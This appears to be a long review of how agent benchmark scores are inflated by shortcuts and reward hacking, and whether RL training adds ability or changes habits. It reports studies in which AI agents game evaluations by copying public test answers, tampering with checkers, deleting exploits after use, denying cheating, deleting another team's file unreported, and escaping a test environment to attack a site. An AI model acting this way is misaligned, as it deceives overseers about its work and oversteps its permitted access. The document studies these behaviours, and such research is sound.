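In one constructed test, a program receives measurements of several variables and has to work out which ones cause which. The software that generated the data always listed causes before their effects, so a solution that considered only earlier variables as possible causes could get the direction of each link without any analysis. Using the order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, a gain (G) of 0.621, so nearly all of the score came from the shortcut. The code looked like an ordinary solution, and a reviewer would have had to know how the data were generated to spot the problem.

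Shao and colleagues report five such gaps, from 0.447 to 1.00. The largest comes from a grading error that gave full credit to an empty submission, which requires no strategy from the agent. The developers of another benchmark, EdgeBench, had already published two of the other figures, which describe faults they found while building it. The five cases show how large the inflation can be, but averaging them wouldn't give a typical value.

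A score gap is also less informative when the groups compared may differ in other ways. In Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403, which gives the gap of 0.447. The tasks were the same, but runs were not randomly assigned to find the paper or not. An agent that looked for the paper and failed may have had less time to derive the answer, in which case 0.403 understates its ability.

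Blocking the shortcut and running the agent again gives a better comparison, though it can also remove legitimate help. NIST describes how the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%. But Hugging Face also holds documentation and software that an agent might use legitimately, and losing access to these could explain some of the drop. There is no such comparison for the sorting network, so Shao and colleagues can show that the agent received credit for a published answer, but not how well it would have done without one.

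### User pressure and explicit instructions

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent that has to build a machine-learning model. Its workspace contains a public test set with the answers, while a private test set stays hidden. After each round, the user reports the public score and asks for a better one. The agent can improve the model, or it can copy the public answers or train the model on them, which raises the public score without making the model any better on new data. This shortcut is always available, and only the conversation changes.

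In a small trial using census data, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the public answers in all ten runs. The public score reached 100% each time, while accuracy on the private set averaged about 81%. GPT-5.4 usually exploited the answers in the first or second round, and Claude Opus 4.6 in the third or fourth.

The main experiment covered 34 tasks and 13 agents, with three runs of up to 30 rounds for each combination. Exploitation occurred in 403 of the 1,326 runs (30%) and in every task. GPT models exploited the answers in 61.0% of their runs, usually by copying them, while Claude models did so in 27.3%, usually by training on them.

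Chen, Lau and colleagues then varied the user's tone. Four GPT and Claude models each attempted three tasks once per setting, which gives 12 runs in each row:

| User's tone | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average round of first exploitation | Private performance (0 to 1, by rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 3 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Firm | 7 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| Demanding | 9 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
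| Abusive | 5 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

With the demanding user, who wrote messages such as "This still is not enough!!!", exploitation appeared about 15 rounds earlier than with the encouraging user, and the resulting model did worse on private data. Abuse partly reversed the trend, but with so few runs the difference between nine and five could easily be due to chance.

The wording of the task had a larger effect. With the standard prompt, all 12 runs involved exploitation. When the prompt described the public answers as part of a held-out test rather than as training data, nine of 12 did. When it explicitly prohibited using them for training, tuning or prediction, one did. The agents, tasks and exposed answers were the same each time, so the difference reflects the agents' choices rather than their abilities. Many of them may have read the standard prompt as permission, since the user had asked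 only for a higher public score.

One run shows why the milder wording often failed. Claude Opus 4.6 reread the reminder and decided not to train on the answers, but then copied them into its submission. The submission scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.01 on the private one. In another run, under the explicit prohibition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the same kind of shortcut but dropped the idea after rereading the instruction.

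A result of 1 in 12 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 38%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by looking up published solutions. The rate fell to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure.

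The strict prompt also changed how the models cheated, with models searching the web less and probing the software running the test more often. Four models cheated more after a warning, but each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so some of those increases may be chance. An explicit instruction takes little effort to add and is clearly worth including, but designers who rely on one still need to close the benchmark's shortcuts.

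### Whether stronger models exploit more

Chen, Lau and colleagues also found that stronger agents, as measured by their rank on the private test sets, tended to exploit the public answers more. The rank correlation between strength and exploitation rate was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30. NIST cites a similar result from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who made versions of common benchmarks that agents could not pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

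The correlation depends heavily on differences between model families. The published rates imply that the nine GPT and Claude models account for 388 of the 403 exploitative runs. The other 15 came from the 408 runs by the three Llama models and DeepSeek R1, which are older. Exploiting the answers can also lower an agent's measured strength. GPT-5.4 did so in 97.1% of its runs but ranked just above the middle on private data, partly because many GPT runs ended soon after reaching a perfect public score, leaving no time for real improvement.

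In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety risks, published results that don't fit a simple link between a model's strength and how often it cheats. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for GPT-6.2 and two Gemini 4 models come from the tracker's page, and the rest come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

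| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

OpenAI and Anthropic models hold the seven lowest places. Their order is uncertain because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between them and the models at the bottom is far too large to be noise.

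The two sets of results can both be right. An agent has to find a shortcut before it can use one, so

chance of exploiting = chance of finding the shortcut × chance of using it once found.

How often an agent finds a shortcut depends mainly on its ability, while how often it uses one it has found depends mainly on its propensity. Suppose a weak agent finds a shortcut in 10% of runs and uses it in 90% of those. It exploits the task in 9% of all runs. A stronger agent that finds the shortcut in 90% of runs and uses it in half of those exploits the task in 45%. If its developer then trains it to use the shortcut in only 1% of the runs where it finds it, the rate falls to 0.9%, although the agent is as good at finding shortcuts as before.

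On this account, exploitation rises with strength as long as developers do little about the second factor. The low cheating rates for OpenAI and Anthropic models suggest that these developers have since reduced it. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models of similar ability can also differ widely in how often they cheat. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon had the same full-pass rate in Bank-World, but Grok 4.7's cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests is more than twice that of any Gemini 4 model.

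This is still an inference, because Gray Swan's comparison doesn't hold training constant and the developers may have changed many things between releases. A model might also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found that o3's willingness to break a promise depended on what it believed about its grader.

A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence that training can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for solving programming problems but left a loophole that let it replace the function that checked its answers. For comparison, they also trained a model without the loophole. In every run they observed, the model with the loophole learned to use it within about 80 to 100 training steps, and it used the loophole 79% of the time when evaluated. Developers who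 leave loopholes in their training tasks may therefore produce agents that look for them in other tasks.

The rates also depend on the task and on what counts as cheating. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. This differs from copying test answers, and a model could be prone to one but not the other. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents chances to skip checks or tamper with the scoring, and its rates for 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to only 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

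Cybersecurity tests have produced more cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on such tasks and caught all five cheating. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They had been looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Tasks that ask an agent to break into systems may make the target harder to distinguish from the test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute review of recent evidence, suggests that models may also cheat more severely when they are stuck. A rate of 0.8% on ordinary tasks therefore does not guarantee similar behaviour on hard ones.

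### Why exploitation is hard to detect

Asking the agent whether it cheated is unreliable, since most of the five models in the UK tests would not admit to cheating. The record of a run can also be incomplete. Wang, Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a model that deleted its exploit after using it.

Comparing public and private scores works well in some cases. The agents in the census trial scored 100% on the public set and about 81% on the private one, which is a clear warning. But the size of the gap depends on how well an honest solution would do. In a task on Russian text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 in public and 0.97 in private when it copied the public answers, and 0.97 on both when it worked honestly under the explicit prohibition. The 0.03 gap from copying could easily pass for ordinary variation.

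*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways to detect cheating on programming problems where agents could easily cheat, for instance by editing the test files. A model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests helped little.

Less obvious cases are harder to judge. Chen, Lau and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's verdicts on individual rounds with those of human reviewers and found that they agreed on 197 of 214. Of the model's 17 errors, 15 were missed exploits, so the figure of 403 exploitative runs is probably too low. The human reviewers sometimes disagreed with one another too.

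Shao and colleagues found that the most common shortcuts were the easiest to detect. Copying from a paper leaves a search and a download in the record. The tests they constructed included rarer shortcuts that leave almost nothing suspicious. In one, a timing benchmark used the same inputs for a practice run and the measured run, so a program that stored its practice answers appeared to finish almost instantly. Storing answers is normal programming, so a judge that read only the code would have no reason to flag it.

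Estimates of how often agents cheat can depend on how carefully auditors check the runs. Kouremetis notes that NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of recorded runs on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. He checked 1,518 trajectories individually in his own audit and found that, in runs without a warning, cheating accounted for 37.1% of passes. Removing those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The two audits covered different models and counted different things, so the quality of the search explains only part of the difference.

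Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building in shortcuts whose use they can detect automatically. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks in a workspace where they can tamper with the evaluation, and detects inflated scores by comparing them with a clean reference score. With a planted shortcut, researchers can count how often agents take it without relying on a judge's opinion. But they learn little from the count about shortcuts they didn't think of, and agents may take an obvious shortcut more or less often than they would exploit the accidental flaws in a real benchmark.

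## Whether reward training adds ability or changes habits

Suppose training on a reward raises an airline agent's pass rate from 30% to 60%. The agent may have learned to handle requests that it always failed before. Or it may already have been able to handle most requests, and now does so more often. A single pass rate can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to developers because, if training only makes an agent more reliable, the starting model limits what it can do.

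### Comparing one attempt with many

Researchers usually test for new ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. At k = 1 it measures reliability, and at large k it shows how many tasks a model can solve at all. The invented example below uses ten tasks to compare an untrained model with two possible results of training.

| Model | Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@64 |
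|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% on eight tasks, 0 on two | 8% | 80% |
| More reliable | 90% on six tasks, 0 on four | 54% | 60% |
| More able | 60% on nine tasks, 0 on one | 54% | 90% |

Both trained models score 54% on an ordinary benchmark, but when given 64 attempts at each task, one solves fewer tasks than the untrained model and the other solves more.

The test is imperfect because a model can guess some answers correctly if it gets enough attempts. It can also fail tasks that it occasionally solves if it gets too few. For example, a model with a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail 64 times in a row about 53% of the time.

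### The dispute over mathematical reasoning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to models trained with automatically checked rewards on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In another training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

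Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 questions, and the trained model for 23. The coding results showed the same pattern, and guessing a program that passes every test is very difficult.

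Training also makes a model's answers more alike, which lowers its chance of finding a rare solution. When Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of a trained model's answers to match the untrained model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems at large k. They concluded that the training made models more likely to find solutions they could already find. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its starting model at every k.

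*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers some evidence against that limit. After training with correct rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the best result from 16 attempts per problem. But 16 attempts is a much easier standard to beat than 128 or 256, and a Llama model trained the same way didn't meet it.

A second group of experiments tested whether the reward needs to contain any information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers.

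*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much an update can change a word's probability. Random rewards encourage and discourage each behaviour equally often, but clipping can make their effects uneven. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A word with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 100%, so the limit restricts only decreases. Random rewards can therefore strengthen a model's existing habits, which in this case included reasoning in the style of computer code.

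Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes two alternatives:

- **Memorised problems.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Training may have made it easier for the model to recall answers it had already seen.
- **Model strength.** Another study found the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains, and saw gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

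The review describes the question as open. It also reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition, and that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. On the new arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt, with no training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its untrained version with good prompting before the training is credited with improving reasoning. For this model and benchmark, a gain of about 20 points is therefore not enough to show new ability. Correct rewards still did better on MATH-500 and were the only rewards that worked reliably on new problems.

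### Repeating the test with a search agent

Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction with an environment might let models learn something new. A search agent can use one result to decide what to look up next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it first has to find the director's name. If the agent is allowed only one search per attempt, more attempts won't help much.

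Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions. One learned by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of interaction per attempt.

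| Type of question | Untrained | Fine-tuned on examples | Trained with GRPO | Gained / lost with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 / 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 / 1 |

On the dependent searches, the GRPO-trained model's lead over the untrained model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. The two models scored almost the same with one attempt, so an ordinary benchmark score would not have shown the difference.

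Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what agents can do on tasks with dependent steps. Their evidence is suggestive, but the numbers are small. Independent and dependent search questions each showed five gains and one loss. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Combining the two types gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Because the two types had the same counts, these results don't show that dependent steps made the difference.

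The comparison with fine-tuning is clearer. On the dependent searches, the GRPO version solved nine questions that the fine-tuned version never solved, while the fine-tuned version solved only one that the GRPO version never did. Both had trained on the same 200 questions, so the training method probably mattered.

Zhai and colleagues also found that GRPO training changed the agent's use of search results more than the searches themselves, and that it mainly favoured strategies the untrained model already used some of the time. If the agent can now answer new questions, it may be because it combines familiar steps more reliably.

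### What changed in a coding agent

For coding agents, the evidence comes mainly from changes in behaviour. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project for training agents. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on another model's coding trajectories, then used reinforcement learning on short programming problems, with a reward of 1 for passing all the tests. They compared the agent before and after reinforcement learning on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per task.

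Eighteen tasks changed from fail to pass, and one changed from pass to fail. The agent also worked differently:

| Average per attempt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 40.5 | 53.3 |
| Tool calls | 31.3 | 40.9 |
| Words or word fragments of explicit reasoning | 30.3 | 65.4 |
| Phrases in which the agent corrected itself | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Failed tool calls | 5.9 | 8.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 19% to 33%, but average reward fell from 0.652 to 0.541 among attempts that produced a result instead of timing out or crashing. These figures imply that the share of attempts producing a result roughly doubled, from about 29% to 61%. The agent improved because it finished more attempts, although a smaller share of them succeeded. Raoof and colleagues attribute this lower success rate to the newly finished attempts being on harder tasks.

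Raoof and colleagues describe the result as a genuine change in capability, and give good reasons to think the agent wasn't exploiting the grader. But their evidence doesn't rule out a change in habits. The earlier agent might have solved many of the 18 tasks with more attempts or more time. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt fails three times in a row 34% of the time. Comparing the two agents over many attempts would help settle this, but they didn't run that test.

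A second training run shows that the habits depend on the training tasks. It used the same starting model and method, but trained on freelance-style tasks that a language model had checked. This agent learned to take fewer turns, make 8% fewer tool calls and correct itself 59% less often. Its average reward on financial tasks still rose, from 0.173 to 0.224. Because more exploration helped on the coding tasks and less helped on the financial ones, neither habit is a general sign of greater ability.

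The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on the starting model. When Raoof and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B, without the earlier training on trajectories, its pass rate on the 100 coding tasks fell from 5.3% to 1.0%. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning works best when the model already shows some of the right behaviour.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) found a similar change in how an agent chose its tools. After reinforcement learning, general command-line calls fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of its tool calls, and the agent used specialised tools more. It also got better at checking its work and recovering from failed commands, though recovery remained its weakest skill. These changes may reflect a real improvement in skill, but the agent could also have formed a habit of choosing suitable tools more often.

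### Using a tool without needing it

A correct answer that follows a tool call doesn't show that the tool was necessary. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to identify the material of a glove in a photograph. It wrote code that reloaded and displayed the same photograph, then answered. A model without tools got the answer right on its first try.

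Guo and colleagues studied two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to crop images, enlarge them or calculate values. They compared each agent with two alternatives: the same agent with instructions not to use tools, and a separate model trained on similar material without tool calls. At least one of the alternatives solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved.

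These percentages somewhat favour the alternatives, because either one could supply the correct answer. Comparing each agent only with its own tool-free version avoids this problem. On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, having tools corrected 9.3% of the answers and spoiled 9.4%. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%, so tools made almost no overall difference for either agent.

Guo and colleagues also removed the results of DeepEyesV2's tool calls but left the calls in the record. The agent's answer was still right, or still wrong, on 90.8% of chart questions. When they kept the results and removed the calls, this figure was 85.8%. Writing the call seems to have affected this agent's answers more than seeing the result did. Thyme showed a slight difference in the other direction.

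These findings apply less well to customer service, because an airline agent can't know a customer's booking without looking it up, whereas a photograph already contains most of what an image agent needs. Search questions fall in between, because the model may remember the answer. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning increased unnecessary tool calls. Its alternative has the agent try each training question with and without tools, then trains it to make only the calls it needs. Average accuracy rose by 1.85 points and tool calls fell by 18%, so many of the original calls were a habit the agent could lose without becoming less accurate.

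### Whether gains carry over to another benchmark

If training has improved a broad ability, the agent should also do better on other benchmarks that need that ability. In *Trajectory2Gym*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested several tool-using models on both BFCL and τ²-bench. The table shows three of them, along with the untrained Qwen3-8B.

| Model | BFCL (%) | τ²-bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 67.30 | 25.00 |
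| EnvFactory-8B | 77.55 | 26.67 |
| Trajectory2Gym, 8B | 78.62 | 74.17 |
| Simia Tau-SFT, 8B | 43.08 | 42.50 |

EnvFactory-8B and the Trajectory2Gym model have nearly the same score on BFCL, and both score 68% on its basic multi-turn items. On τ²-bench, their scores differ by 47.5 points. A high BFCL score is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will serve customers in τ²-bench.

The gap doesn't show that one training method is better. The Trajectory2Gym model was trained on examples, without reinforcement learning, and some of those examples came from τ²-bench's own training tasks. The test tasks were different, but the model had been trained in the same three domains. More than half of the gap comes from telecom, where it scored 95% and EnvFactory-8B scored 12.5%. The Trajectory2Gym model may have learned a real but narrow ability to deal with telecom faults.

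Simia Tau-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, scores 17.5 points higher than Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench but 24 points lower on BFCL. It failed all 100 of BFCL's non-live parallel items, which require several calls at once, while Qwen3-8B passed 94% of them. It still passed 88.5% of the items that need one simple call. Its failure on every parallel item suggests that it had stopped making parallel calls or had changed their format, though Hu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

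In OpenThoughts-Agent, the gains did carry over. Its best reinforcement-learning tasks each required writing a single short function, without exploring a large project. Training on them still raised the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, from 6.7% to 13.5%. Persistence and self-correction are useful in both settings, so a change in working habits could explain this gain too.

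### When the score falls but the ability remains

Training can also make an agent look less able than it is. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 300 BFCL tasks. During training, the model began to mix up the markers that show where a tool call starts and a message ends. Eventually it often opened a tool call and immediately ended the message without naming a tool.

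Hao and colleagues tested what the model could still do on another tool-use benchmark, ACEBench. They ran the benchmark once with the tool-call format used in training and once with ACEBench's own format.

| Version of the model | BFCL (%) | ACEBench, training format (%) | ACEBench, own format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0 | 24.75 |
| GRPO alternating with supervised training | 25.75 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

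After GRPO, the model scored zero in the training format but almost as well as before in ACEBench's own format. It could still choose suitable tools but could no longer write the calls correctly in the training format. After imitating BFCL examples, the model scored 24.1% in the training format and zero in ACEBench's.

The evidence covers only simple tasks. The untrained model scored 2.5% or less on ACEBench's multi-turn tasks in either format, so it had almost no multi-turn ability to preserve. Hao and colleagues also reported the ACEBench comparison for only one very small model.

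Their most successful remedy for this model, shown in the last row of the table, alternated GRPO with supervised training on correct solutions to failed tasks and on written reflections about the model's attempts. The BFCL score rose to 25.75%, but both ACEBench scores were lower than before training. Whether the model appears much better or worse at using tools after training therefore depends on the benchmark.

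## How to test whether a score reflects the reward or the agent's ability

When one agent outscores another, the gap may come from the scoring rule, the agents' habits, their abilities or the software around them. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

| What changes | What stays fixed | What a difference shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring rule | The recorded runs | The rule affects the score | Which rule is better, and how agents would behave if they trained on the new one |
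| The prompt | The model, tasks and rule | The model could already do what it does under the better prompt | Which words mattered, and whether another prompt would do more |
| The training reward | The starting model, data and method | The reward changed the agent's behaviour | Whether the agent gained ability or only habits |
| Access to a shortcut | The model, tasks and rule | Part of the score depended on the shortcut | Whether blocking it also removed legitimate help |
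| The model | The tasks, rule and scaffold | The models differ in a way that matters under this rule | Whether they differ in ability or in habits |

Regrading HAL's τ-bench episodes changed only the scoring, while ASTRA's three training runs differed only in their reward. After the reward changes, comparing pass@k at large k helps distinguish new ability from greater reliability. After a shortcut is removed, the score gap G shows how much the shortcut had inflated the score.

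Rescoring can also overturn a finding. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) predicted that agents would do worse when faults became more frequent during an episode than when the same average number of faults occurred at a steady rate. Under the scoring rule they had chosen in advance, GPT-5 showed a small but significant difference (0.011, p = 0.034). The difference disappeared when they rescored the same episodes by comparing the submitted data with the correct data.

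Prompt experiments are easiest to interpret when the new prompt adds no information about the task. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested whether agents would submit an action when a necessary record was missing. It kept the tool responses the same but presented the relevant ones as a package. Submissions fell from 23 to 13 of 43 cases for a Qwen model, from 20 to 14 for GLM and from 23 to 18 for DeepSeek. The evidence of a drop was clear for Qwen, whose confidence interval excluded zero.

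When a prompt doesn't change a model's behaviour, we learn little about the model's ability. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes adding a sentence that told models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. Their behaviour barely changed. The models may have been unable to act on their confidence, or they may have had a habit of answering that was too strong for one added sentence to change.

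It helps to test several wordings of the same scoring rule, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* does. One version deducts 3 points for a wrong answer and gives 0 for "I don't know", while another gives 0 for a wrong answer and 0.75 for "I don't know". In both, answering has the higher expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%, so a model that follows the rule should abstain on the same questions.

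### Two models under two rules

In this invented example, two agents each handle the same 100 customer requests. On each request, an agent makes the right change, makes a wrong change, or stops and asks. One scoring rule counts only successes, while a second also deducts a point for each wrong change.

| Agent and prompt | Right | Wrong | Asks | Success only | Errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
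| A, usual prompt | 56 | 8 | 36 | 56 | 48 |
| B, usual prompt | 68 | 28 | 4 | 68 | 40 |
| A, told to act when it can | 64 | 12 | 24 | 64 | 52 |
| B, told to act when it can | 69 | 30 | 1 | 69 | 39 |

With the usual prompt, B leads by 12 points under the first rule and trails by 8 under the second. These scores give three effects:

- **Main effect of the model.** B's average lead over the two rules is (12 − 8) / 2 = 2 points.
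- **Main effect of the rule.** The penalty lowers A's score by 8 and B's by 28, an average of 18 points.
- **Interaction.** B's lead changes by −8 − 12 = −20 points when the rule changes.

Each agent is clearly ahead under one of the two rules, which the average lead of 2 points does not show. The interaction equals the difference in wrong changes (28 against 8), because the rules differ only in how they treat those changes.

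The reversal doesn't prove that either rule is wrong. If a rule deducts c points for a wrong change, A scores 56 − 8c and B scores 68 − 28c, so they tie at c = 0.6. A company whose staff can easily undo mistakes might set c below 0.6 and prefer B, while an airline whose agent cancels tickets might set it much higher and prefer A. To show that a rule is wrong, researchers need outside evidence, such as human reviews that find it passes failed work. A ranking that holds under two rules doesn't prove either one right, because both can share the same flaw.

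The new prompt tests whether A's lower success rate comes from a habit of asking. When both agents get the prompt, B's lead under the success-only rule shrinks from 12 points to 5. Seven of the 12 points therefore depended on how readily the agents acted by default. The other five could reflect ability or a habit that the prompt didn't change. Comparing A's new score with B's old one would give a gap of four points, but only A would have had the extra instruction.

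Under the rule that penalises errors, the same prompt increases A's lead from 8 points to 13. So the share of a gap that a prompt closes also depends on the rule.

### A real experiment with two scaffolds and two rules

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar two-by-two experiment on their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent must download pages of trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. The original scaffold did nearly all of this itself, including retrying failed requests and submitting the records. The original scorer checked the format of the submission and the agent's own description of it, but not whether the records were right. An invented set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set.

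Zhang and colleagues tested seven models with the original scaffold and with a reduced one that left these decisions to the model. They scored every episode by the original rule and by an F1 score that compares the records with the correct ones. Four of the models illustrate the pattern:

| Model | Original scaffold, original rule | Original scaffold, record F1 | Reduced scaffold, original rule | Reduced scaffold, record F1 |
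|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Every model submitted identical data with the original scaffold, so a better scoring rule couldn't separate them. When the researchers reduced the scaffold, the original rule did separate the models, but it scored GPT-5 lower than Claude Fable 5 for equally correct records and gave Llama more than half marks for wrong ones. They had to change both the scaffold and the rule to measure how well the models did the work.

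The experiment covered one task, with five runs per model and condition. The reduced scaffold also required the model to write out the whole set of records itself. When software did this instead, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records, so its score of zero partly reflects trouble submitting them.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that a score can support a claim about a model's ability only if the scaffold leaves the model to make the decisions that the benchmark claims to test, and if those decisions vary. In one version, the model's only choice after a fault was to retry or skip, and no model skipped in 120 episodes, so running more episodes like these wouldn't show which models make that choice well.

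### How many tasks and runs a comparison needs

In the invented example, the prompt raised A's success rate by eight points. The strength of that evidence depends on how many individual results changed. McNemar's test measures it using only the tasks on which the two runs disagree. Suppose A passed 11 tasks it had previously failed and failed 3 it had previously passed. If the prompt had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. With 20 and 12, the gain would still be eight points, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

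Pairing results by task removes much of the noise caused by some tasks being harder than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks a paired comparison needs:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from task to task, σ² is a model's variance between runs of the same task, and K is the number of runs per task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the first factor is 7.85. If each model runs once and can only pass or fail, the formula becomes roughly

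n = 7.85 × d / δ²

where d is the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, provide realistic values for d. They ran seven models on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Repeated runs of the same model in the same scaffold typically disagreed on 13% of tasks, and runs of different models on 26%. Detecting a five-point difference would then require:

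| Assumptions | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| One run each, disagreement on 13% of tasks | About 410 |
| One run each, disagreement on 26% of tasks | About 820 |
| Miller's example values (ω² = 1/9, σ² = 1/6), one run each | About 1,400 |
| The same values, ten runs each | About 450 |

By contrast, the airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks. With one run per task and disagreement on 26% of them, it can reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

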